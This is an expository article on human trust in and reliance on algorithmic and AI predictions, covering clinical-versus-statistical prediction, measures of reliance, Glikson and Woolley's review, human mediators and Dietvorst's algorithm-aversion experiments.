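# Trust in algorithmic predictions and the role of human mediators

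## Trust, reliance and how they are measured

People often have to choose between a person's forecast and an algorithm's. A driver stuck in traffic may guess that a side road will be quicker, while the navigation app gives a shorter time for the main road. Researchers use "algorithm" to mean any formula, statistical model or AI system that produces a prediction or recommendation, including a points table for parole decisions. They have compared algorithmic forecasts with human ones for about a century, and have also studied how people use them. They have found that people reject algorithms that predict better than they do, but also follow algorithms that are plainly wrong.

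### When rejecting the algorithm is a mistake

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies that compared human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The statistical forecasts were more accurate overall, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

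Even a very simple formula could match or beat expert judgement. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest case Meehl found, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors for men who came before the Illinois Parole Board, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared a cut-off of ten favourable factors with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The cut-off was right about 86 percent of the men it marked as safe to release and 51 percent of those it marked as likely to reoffend. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 percent for one psychiatrist and 80 and 51 percent for the other. The formula was therefore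 one percentage point better than the first psychiatrist on the men marked as safe and tied with the second on those marked as likely to reoffend, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the data, was on average about 10 percent more accurate than clinical prediction, in which a person combines the data by judgement. The rule was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them a person who ignored it would have lost little accuracy. But human judgement was substantially more accurate far less often. The rule is therefore the better choice when it is not known which method suits the task. Psychologists use the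 term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for a human forecast over an algorithm's that is at least as accurate.

Recht thinks that statistics wins these contests almost by definition, and his reasons also mark out where the result stops applying. The contests allow only a few outcomes, fixed in advance. The person and the formula work from the same data, and the score is an average over many cases. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. Nothing in the files separates the 30 from the 70, so a forecaster has to give all of them the same probability, p. If the penalty is the squared distance between p and what happens (1 for a new crime, 0 for none), the average penalty is

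0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

and it is lowest at p = 0.3, the group's own rate, where it equals 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.5 pays 0.25. A table of past rates aims straight at the best available number, and the most a clinician can do is match it, as long as new cases resemble old ones.

Recht notes that medical risk scores lose their value within years but may stay in use unchanged for decades. A person may also know something that a statistical table leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. He proposed counting how often people are right when they declare an exception, and ignoring those who do worse than the table. This works for a clinician with a long record of written predictions, but it helps a prisoner with only one hearing less. Recht also objects that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that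 no score includes.

These comparisons also test the person alone against the formula alone, but in most workplaces a person reads the formula's output and then decides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The outcome therefore depends on when people follow the algorithm as well as on how accurate it is.

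### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes this willingness from the act of taking a risk, and also from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. The employee then runs little risk and doesn't need to trust the colleague. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts that boss with bad news.

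Mayer and colleagues defined trust with people in mind. Their definition requires the truster to see the trusted party as having a will of its own, which a parole table does not have. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See avoided this problem by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They also adapted the grounds on which people trust one another to machines. Ability corresponds to the system's performance, integrity to the process by which it works, and benevolence to the purpose for which its designers built it. Other researchers divide trust by its source into cognitive trust, which rests on judging a system competent and reliable, and emotional trust, which rests on feeling.

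Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of following the system's output. People can have one without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point to people who put little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway.

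Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

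Parasuraman and Riley named these failures in 1997. They defined use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to fall into automation bias, where they use an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when managers and designers automate a task without regard to how this affects the performance of the people left working with the automation.

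Disuse is often reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which designers cause when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is. For example, a fault might occur once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm might detect every fault but also sound in 5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks, the alarm would sound about 51 times, and only one of those would signal a real fault. An operator who learned to ignore the alarm would be right about 50 times but would miss the real fault.

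A person's trust can also be well calibrated on average but not in individual cases. Lee and See say trust has resolution when it rises and falls with differences in capability, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. Someone who places the same moderate trust in a system in every situation shows neither resolution nor temporal specificity.

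### Measuring trust and reliance

Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers on trust in AI and found that experiments often did not include every element of the definition: vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude. A participant with nothing at stake is not vulnerable, so a high questionnaire score may reflect only confidence in the system, which Mayer and colleagues distinguished from trust.

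Reliance is easier to observe. For numerical estimates psychologists use a procedure called the judge–advisor system. A participant makes a first estimate, sees a piece of advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a participant moves from a first estimate towards the advice. If the first estimate is 60, the advice 80 and the final estimate 70, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that the participant adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people. Participants moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the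 adviser suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. People tend to favour their own estimate, even though the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than a single one.

When the advice is close to the first estimate, the formula can produce extreme weights from small movements. With a first estimate of 60, advice of 61 and a final estimate of 64, the weight is 4. A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't include the true answer. In the example with a weight of 0.5, if the truth is 80, the participant has halved an error of 20 and should have moved further, but if the truth is 62, the participant has increased an error of 2 to 8.

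The same problem is clearer in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose Anna and Ben each decide 100 cases with help from a system that is right in 80 of them, and each follows it 80 times. Anna accepts 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the 20 she rejects include 15 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she rejects a wrong one, which gives her 75 + 15 = 90 correct decisions. Ben accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. He rejects the other 4 wrong answers, so he makes 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions.

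| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Someone who always follows | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Ben's figures are what one would expect if he had chosen the 80 cases at random. He follows the system at exactly the rate at which it is right, so he looks perfectly calibrated if only those two rates are compared, yet he would have done better to follow it every time. He cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Ben does both far more often than Anna, although they rely on the system equally often.

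Counting correct decisions is an improvement but can also mislead. If a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a person who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions. Someone who accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones also makes 80 correct decisions, but catches half the system's errors, while the person who always follows catches none. Researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad output separately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this practice from studies that measure only the joint result.

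Agreeing with a system is not always relying on it. If someone would have answered yes anyway, the system's yes changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records people's answers before they see the advice, then looks at cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both. People who were right at first can keep their answer or give it up for wrong advice, and people who were wrong can accept the right advice or reject it. Overreliance in this narrower sense means abandoning a correct answer. The method suits laboratories better than hospitals or courtrooms, where people seldom write down an answer before seeing the system's advice.

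The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why the separation matters. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the separate assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed the advice more often, although the experimenters had ensured the system was no more accurate in those cases. When the two disagreed, seeing the disagreement made no difference. The extra information made people more compliant without making them better at spotting errors. Researchers who recorded only how often people followed the advice could easily have reported this as a success.

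Few studies have tested appropriate reliance with objective measures. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and ended with 22 such papers, most of them published since 2023. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, so there is little evidence about nurses, judges and others who read algorithmic outputs as part of their job.

### People between the system and the decision

The driver in traffic reads the forecast, acts on it and arrives late if it was wrong. Organisations often divide these roles among several people. Vereschak and colleagues use the example of a university that selects students with an AI system, where a group may make the decisions and the students affected never use the system. A clerk there might read an applicant's score and summarise it for a committee, which then admits or rejects the applicant. The applicant is the decision subject, the person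 the prediction is about.

A mediator is a person who stands between a system and those who act on its output or are affected by it. The clerk is a mediator, and so is a doctor who reads a risk score and also treats the patient, or a judge who reads one and also decides on bail, because the prediction reaches the patient or defendant only through them.

The division of roles between clerk, committee and applicant makes both trust and reliance harder to measure. A committee that sees only the clerk's summary may follow it because its members trust the system or because they trust the clerk, and researchers cannot tell which by measuring how much weight the members give the advice. The committee's trust in the clerk fits the definition by Mayer and colleagues without adjustment because the clerk, unlike the system, has a will of their own. The applicant is vulnerable to everyone's errors but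 has no estimate to revise, so researchers have to ask applicants about trust directly or observe whether they accept the decision.

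## Glikson and Woolley's review of what makes people trust AI

The applicant, the clerk and the committee may each have different reasons for trusting a system. Glikson and Woolley (2020), in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, collected research from several disciplines on these reasons because they wanted to know when employees would accept AI at work. They searched Google Scholar and then three databases for business, engineering and psychology, covering 1999 to 2019, and reviewed 150 articles, according to Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*.

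Glikson and Woolley use "AI" to mean technologies that interact with their environment and aim to simulate human intelligence. This definition is narrower than that of "algorithm" and would exclude Burgess's table of parole factors.

### Forms of AI and kinds of trust

The review sorts AI systems by the form people encounter and by their machine intelligence, meaning what they can do. A robot that repeats a scripted greeting and one that adapts to a visitor's answers have the same form but differ in machine intelligence. More capable systems raise people's expectations and are usually harder to understand.

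| Form | What the user meets | Usual course of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | A physical machine | Starts low and rises with direct experience |
| Virtual agent | A distinct character without a body, such as a chatbot or an avatar | Starts high and often falls |
| Embedded system | No visible character, only the output of software such as a search engine or a map | Starts high and often falls |

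The review also distinguishes cognitive trust from emotional trust. Cognitive trust depends on evidence and usually grows slowly. Emotional trust, such as comfort or a sense of connection, can be much stronger than the evidence supports. For example, someone may know that a chatbot invents references and still feel comfortable asking it about a divorce.

Glikson and Woolley concluded that cognitive trust depends on a system's tangibility, transparency, reliability and immediacy behaviours (gestures and responses that create a sense of closeness). They linked emotional trust to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine. The task also affects trust. The evidence for these factors varies considerably in quality.

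Tangibility is whether people can see or touch the system. Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but those in the room with it were more likely to obey its odd request to put books in the bin. Obeying the robot shows reliance on it, but politeness may explain that as well as trust does.

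Research on reliability faces the same difficulty. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had a home robot behave either correctly or erratically before it made strange requests, such as pouring orange juice on a plant. People who saw the erratic robot rated it less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. How much reliability seems to matter therefore depends on whether researchers measure trust by ratings or by behaviour.

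DeSteno, Breazeal and colleagues (2012) ran a well-controlled test of immediacy behaviours in *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange*. They first found that leaning away, crossing the arms, and touching the face and hands predicted selfish play between strangers. They then programmed a robot to make these gestures. People trusted the robot less when it did, and treated it differently in a game for money. Since the robot could repeat the gestures exactly, other differences between partners cannot explain the result.

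*Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Min Kyung Lee, 2018) describes an online experiment in which people's trust in an algorithm depended on the task. Participants read about decisions that either a manager or an algorithm had made about employees. They trusted both equally to assign work or set schedules, but trusted the algorithm less to hire people or evaluate their performance, because they thought it lacked intuition. The decisions were hypothetical and did not affect anyone's job.

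The best-known study of human likeness is *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), in which Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, some used a self-driving car, and some used the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the car with human features most. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites a later robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which human likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. In the simulator, however, the human features mainly increased people's confidence that the car would drive competently, which is cognitive trust, so human likeness does not work only through feelings.

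### How trust changes with experience

Glikson and Woolley found that trust in robots develops much as trust between people does. People are wary of an unfamiliar robot and relax once they have worked with it. They often begin with high expectations of virtual agents and embedded systems, then are disappointed by their errors.

Most of the underlying experiments were short, however, so "over time" may mean within one laboratory session. Researchers can observe how people react to a first mistake in that time, but not whether they come back the following week. People's initial trust also depends on what they have heard. Someone whose colleagues complain about a scheduling program will not begin with high trust in it, whatever its form.

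Trust can rise or fall even within one group of users. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four of them. One interviewee lost trust after looking up ChatGPT's references and finding that they did not exist. Another gained trust after checking its answers and finding them accurate or nearly so. In the survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less. Experience may have increased their trust, but it is also possible that students who trusted ChatGPT from the start used it more and that disappointed students stopped using it.

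### Embedded systems

Most predictions reach their users through embedded systems. A nurse or a parole officer sees a number or a coloured warning on a screen. The system has no body or face and makes no gestures, so it lacks much of what raises trust in a robot.

People may not know that AI is involved. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Telling people about the AI may not increase their trust. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people buying health insurance online reported more trust when the AI was not visible.

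Reliability should matter most for an embedded system, but users need to see outcomes to judge how reliable a system is. A driver learns within the hour whether the map was right, while a parole board may wait years and never learns what a prisoner it kept inside would have done. Transparency, meaning how well users can see how a system reaches its output, is therefore the factor designers can most easily change.

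René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) found that transparency can protect trust, but only under certain conditions. Kizilcec studied students on an online course whose grades came from an algorithm that adjusted marks given by other students. Some saw only the grade, some also read an explanation of how the algorithm worked, and some saw the raw marks as well. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the raw marks removed that benefit. Transparency made no difference for students who got the grade they expected.

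### Transparency in a fashion company

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, tested transparency on employees doing their normal jobs at Tapestry, which owns the brands Coach and Kate Spade. The employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown describes the two models in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half the decisions, employees saw recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone in the job could follow. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays.

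When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the complex model, whose reasoning they could not follow, and performed better with it. Overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of them decision makers. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees made up a story about why the model had gone wrong and corrected the recommendation, which the researchers call overconfident troubleshooting. The employees could not do this with the complex model, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

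The experiment is valuable because real stock and revenue were at stake. It shows that employees may reject a model they understand, but not that transparency was the cause, because the two models also differed in their data, their complexity and colleagues' role in building them. An employee might, for example, have rejected the three-week average because it ignored a coming holiday. DeStefano and colleagues report that the models performed at a similar level, but two models can be equally accurate overall while one makes more obvious mistakes.

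Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, isolated the effect better by giving everyone the same predictions. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's. Some saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, some saw a chart for the particular couple, and some saw no chart. In half the conditions, participants also learned after each answer what the couple had actually done.

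The researchers used the weight on advice as their measure of trust, although by the definitions used here it measures reliance. Learning the outcomes raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, but that result depended on the researchers' rule for excluding cases in which the first estimate was already close to the AI's. Neither the charts nor the outcomes improved accuracy by much. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives one reason with an example from the study. A participant estimates 25 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 50 percent, and then answers 75 percent. The weight on advice is (75 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 2, which counts as very high trust, but the advice gave no reason to go above 50 percent.

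Clearer information about results also seems to have helped at the fashion chain Zara. According to the business school IESE, managers often departed from a pricing tool's recommendations, especially when they had too many to check. Zara then gave them feedback on their revenue that was easier to interpret, and the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. The feedback clarified the managers' results and not the pricing model, so Zara's experience fits the speed-dating experiments and doesn't contradict Tapestry's.

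*On Interpretability and Overreliance* compares decisions made with an interpretable model and an opaque one, accounting for people's prior beliefs, and finds that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much. Glikson and Woolley's claim about transparency should therefore be narrower. An explanation can repair trust after an unwelcome result, but its average effect is small, and it may encourage people to overrule good advice or accept bad advice.

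### Problems of measurement

Glikson and Woolley acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Researchers had measured trust in many ways and relied heavily on short experiments with few participants. Trust probably develops differently over months in a workplace where mistakes have consequences.

Small samples are a serious problem when effects are modest. Suppose transparency raises trust by half a standard deviation, which is more than either kind of information achieved in the speed-dating experiments. A study with 20 people in each of two groups would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. Ten such studies would probably produce three or four positive results and six or seven null ones, and a reviewer might try to explain a disagreement that was only due to chance.

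Later reviewers found that the problems had persisted. Vereschak and colleagues found that studies differed widely in design and in how they measured trust, and noted that changes in trust are hard to track in a laboratory. Benk and colleagues found 157 Google Scholar results for "trust in AI" for all years up to 2017, and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023 alone. They analysed 1,156 empirical studies and concluded that most of the work was still exploratory. Researchers kept moving to new applications before working out what trust meant in the old ones, and Western perspectives dominated.

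The reviews are also hard to compare. Of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, 79 came from conference proceedings. Aquilino and colleagues accepted only journal articles that used questionnaires with several questions, which left 45 out of 1,283. The two reviews can therefore share at most four papers, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two reviews of the same studies.

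### Chatbots after the review

Glikson and Woolley's search ended about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Aquilino and colleagues extended the coverage to the end of 2023 and kept the division between cognitive and emotional trust. They hypothesize that emotional trust matters more for human-like systems that people use regularly, and that cognitive trust matters more where mistakes are dangerous. One of the chatbot studies they include complicates this hypothesis, because perceived competence affected trust more than the other two human-like attributes studied.

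Bouyzourn and Birch's survey of students found a similar pattern. Perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of trust in ChatGPT, while human likeness made no significant difference. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others (3.06 against 3.35), which doesn't fit the idea that understanding builds trust. Overall trust correlated most strongly with confidence in ChatGPT's references, which Bouyzourn and Birch interpret as automation bias. But a correlation between two ratings doesn't show that students relied on ChatGPT instead of checking its answers. Two-thirds of the students were also in computer science, so the results may not apply to other students.

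Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, ran a randomised experiment with 270 American Reddit users. An assistant built into the site displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but neither the extra functions nor the rationale reliably affected the other outcomes, including trust. People who thought the assistant intelligent also tended to rate its ability, integrity and benevolence highly. Once the researchers accounted for perceived intelligence, human likeness was associated with benevolence but not reliably with ability or integrity. This is close to Glikson and Woolley's link between human likeness and emotional trust, though it is a correlation and benevolence is not the same as emotional trust.

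The Reddit assistant also shows how chatbots can fit more than one of the three forms. It converses like a virtual agent and, like an embedded system, is part of a service that people already use.

### People between the AI and its users

The framework has two parties, a person and an AI system, so it doesn't cover a clerk who summarises a score for a committee or a doctor who explains one to a patient. But its list of factors suggests why a mediator could matter. A mediator has the face, gestures and conversation that an embedded system lacks. The clerk can explain the score, notice that a committee member looks doubtful, and answer the objection. Committee members may then feel comfortable with a prediction because they feel comfortable with the clerk. A study of bank advisers who passed on AI investment advice tested this role of emotional trust.

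The employees at Tapestry already relied on other people in this way, accepting the opaque model partly because colleagues they respected had helped to build it. Those colleagues vouched for the system, although they did not deliver its recommendations. Someone examining only the model's features would not have discovered their influence.

Later reviews leave such people out by design. Vereschak and colleagues included only studies in which the participant made the final decision, which excludes applicants subject to someone else's decision. Benk and colleagues excluded studies that measured trust in something other than AI, such as the organisation that provides it. These rules keep a review manageable, but they remove the cases in which trust in a person is hardest to separate from trust in a system.

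The parties also face different risks from a wrong prediction. The patient may lose their health, while the doctor who passed on the prediction may lose their reputation or be sued. Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers knew little about what different stakeholders stand to lose. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, so a single trust score for "users" cannot describe both the doctor and the patient.

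## Student forecasts and the loss of trust after an error

Glikson and Woolley found that people often start with high trust in an embedded system and lose it when they see errors. In the 2015 paper that named algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues measured how seeing errors affects people's choices. Berkeley Dietvorst told Knowledge at Wharton that the team had expected people to dislike an algorithm at first and use it more once they saw how well it forecast. Instead, people were willing to use it until they saw it make a mistake.

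### The MBA experiment

In Study 1, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory in Philadelphia played the part of an admissions officer. They read eight facts about real MBA students, such as test scores, work experience and parents' education, and estimated each student's percentile in a ranking of classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and promotions and pay rises over the next two years. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same facts.

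The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups of 90 first went through 15 practice cases and learned each student's true percentile. One of these groups saw the model's estimates, one made their own, and one did both. The fourth group had no practice cases. Everyone then made a single choice, covering ten new cases, between having their bonus depend on their own estimates or on the model's. The bonus was $1 for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth.

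Most people who had not seen the model's results chose the model, and most who had seen them chose themselves. The size of the difference follows from the paper's chi-squared statistic (χ²), which measures how far the groups' choices depart from what one would expect if seeing the model made no difference. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, N in total, with a share p of them choosing the model:

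gap = √(χ² × p(1 − p) × N / (n₁ × n₂))

A comparison of the 90 people who saw both sets of results with the 181 who saw none of the model's gave a χ² of 39.94. If the proportion for the two groups combined (p) was between 0.3 and 0.7, the groups differed by 37 to 41 percentage points.

Participants were, on average, better off choosing the model's estimates than their own. Over the ten paid cases, the model's estimates were off by an average of 22.1 percentiles and the participants' by 26.6. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for the participants'. Out of a possible $10, the average participant would have earned $1.78 with the model's estimates and $1.38 with their own.

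However, some participants had reason to bet on themselves. Of the 90 who saw both sets of results, only 61 saw the model outperform them over their 15 practice cases. The other 29 had done at least as well as the model, so betting on themselves was consistent with what they had seen, although 15 cases are too few to prove much. Among the 61, the gap was still about 33 points by the same formula.

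### Other tasks and another person's forecasts

Four further studies varied the payment, the task and the human forecaster. In the table, errors are in percentiles for students and in ranks for states. The last column applies the formula above with p = 0.5, and compares people who saw both sets of results with people who saw none of the model's results.

| Study | Participants | Task | Human forecaster | Average error (model, human) | Average bonus (model, human) | Drop in share choosing the model |
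|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students | The participant | 22.1, 26.6 | $1.78, $1.38 | About 41 points |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students | The participant | 22.6, 28.6 | $1.77, $1.09 | Not measured |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers by state | The participant | 4.5, 8.9 | $0.48, $0.31 | About 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers by state | The participant | 4.3, 8.3 | $0.49, $0.30 | About 16 points |
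| 4 | 354 | MBA students | Another person | 22.0, 26.6 | $1.79, $1.38 | About 24 points |

In Study 2, all participants saw both sets of results, and the experimenters varied how they paid for accuracy. People were least willing to use the model when an estimate within 20 percentiles of the truth earned the bonus. Under that rule, they were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.67 under the stricter rules), while their confidence in the model hardly changed.

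The model had a much larger advantage in the airline studies. Online participants ranked American states by their number of departing passengers, and their errors were about twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less willing to use it, but the effect was much smaller than in Study 1. The model's larger advantage may explain the difference, though these studies also used different people, fewer practice cases and a single paid forecast.

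In Study 4, the experimenters paired each participant with someone from Study 1, showed them what that person had seen, and asked them to bet on either that person or the model. A committee faces a similar choice between a clerk's forecast and a computer's score. Again, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect. But participants were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than Study 1's participants were to choose it over themselves.

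### Why an error costs an algorithm more

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human after both make the same mistake. A driver who chooses a detour and arrives 20 minutes late will probably dismiss the error, but might stop using a navigation system that suggested the same detour.

The confidence ratings mostly fit this account. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that varied what people saw. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. Seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant. In that study, confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86, and confidence in the person fell from 3.11 to 2.79.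 People therefore seem to judge a stranger's errors almost as severely as a model's, and their own most leniently.

People also expected more of the model to begin with. In Study 3b, those who skipped the practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen both sets of results expected 16 and 9, so seeing the errors lowered expectations of the model and of themselves by about the same proportion, roughly half.

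People's first expectations of the model were far too high, so losing confidence in it was not in itself a mistake. In Study 1, participants who skipped the practice thought 47 percent of the model's estimates would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. Those who saw both their own results and the model's thought 37 percent would, which was closer to the true figure of about 18 percent. They expected only 32 percent of their own estimates to be that close, yet most of them bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters also chose the human, so the model had to look clearly better before most people would use it.

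Beliefs about learning may explain why. In Studies 2 to 4, participants compared the human and the model on several abilities, on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). In Study 2, they rated themselves better at learning from mistakes (3.91) and improving with practice (3.85), and the model better at weighing information consistently (2.33) and avoiding obvious mistakes (2.68). Someone who holds these beliefs could reasonably expect a person to correct an error that a model would keep making.

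The belief about practice was wrong in these experiments. Study 2's participants missed by 29.1 percentiles in the practice cases and by 28.6 in the paid ones, where they received no feedback to learn from. Participants also gave these ratings after making their choice, so they may have been justifying it. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), doubted that "aversion" was the right word, because a person can prefer Thai food to Indian food without disliking Indian food. People may believe that they have better rules or more relevant knowledge than the model.

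Seeing an algorithm make errors is also only one of several causes of distrust. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" of errors alongside a desire for control, moral or emotional unease, a belief that experts know things no algorithm could use, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. In the 2015 studies, some people rejected a model they had never seen err, and others kept using a model after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept algorithms more readily when they don't see the errors, as is often the case for a patient whose doctor consults an algorithm.

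### The wish for a near-perfect forecast

Dietvorst later developed a different explanation with Soaham Bharti. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), they found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12.

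This can make a worse forecaster more attractive. Suppose a model is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, so the model is more accurate. But if the pain of an error grows with its square root, the model's average penalty is √4 = 2 and the person's is lower, at (0 + √10)/2, or about 1.6. With the squared penalty used earlier for the prisoners' files, the model would do much better, with an average penalty of 16 against the person's 50.

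According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, the researchers tested this by giving participants forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty, along with an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As outcomes became harder to predict, the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast fell, as any forecaster's would, but participants became more likely to choose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they had a better chance of being exactly right.

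Whether this is a mistake depends on how errors are penalized. A manager who orders stock loses money on every unit of error, so she should use the method with the lowest average error. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar, where only the exact answer wins, should use the method most likely to be exactly right, even if its average error is higher. Study 1 similarly rewarded near-hits, but the model was better at those as well.

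The 2015 results do not completely fit the new account. In Study 3b, participants generally thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among those who thought so, 63 percent of people who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Seeing errors therefore reduced use of the model even among people who thought it was more likely to be perfect.

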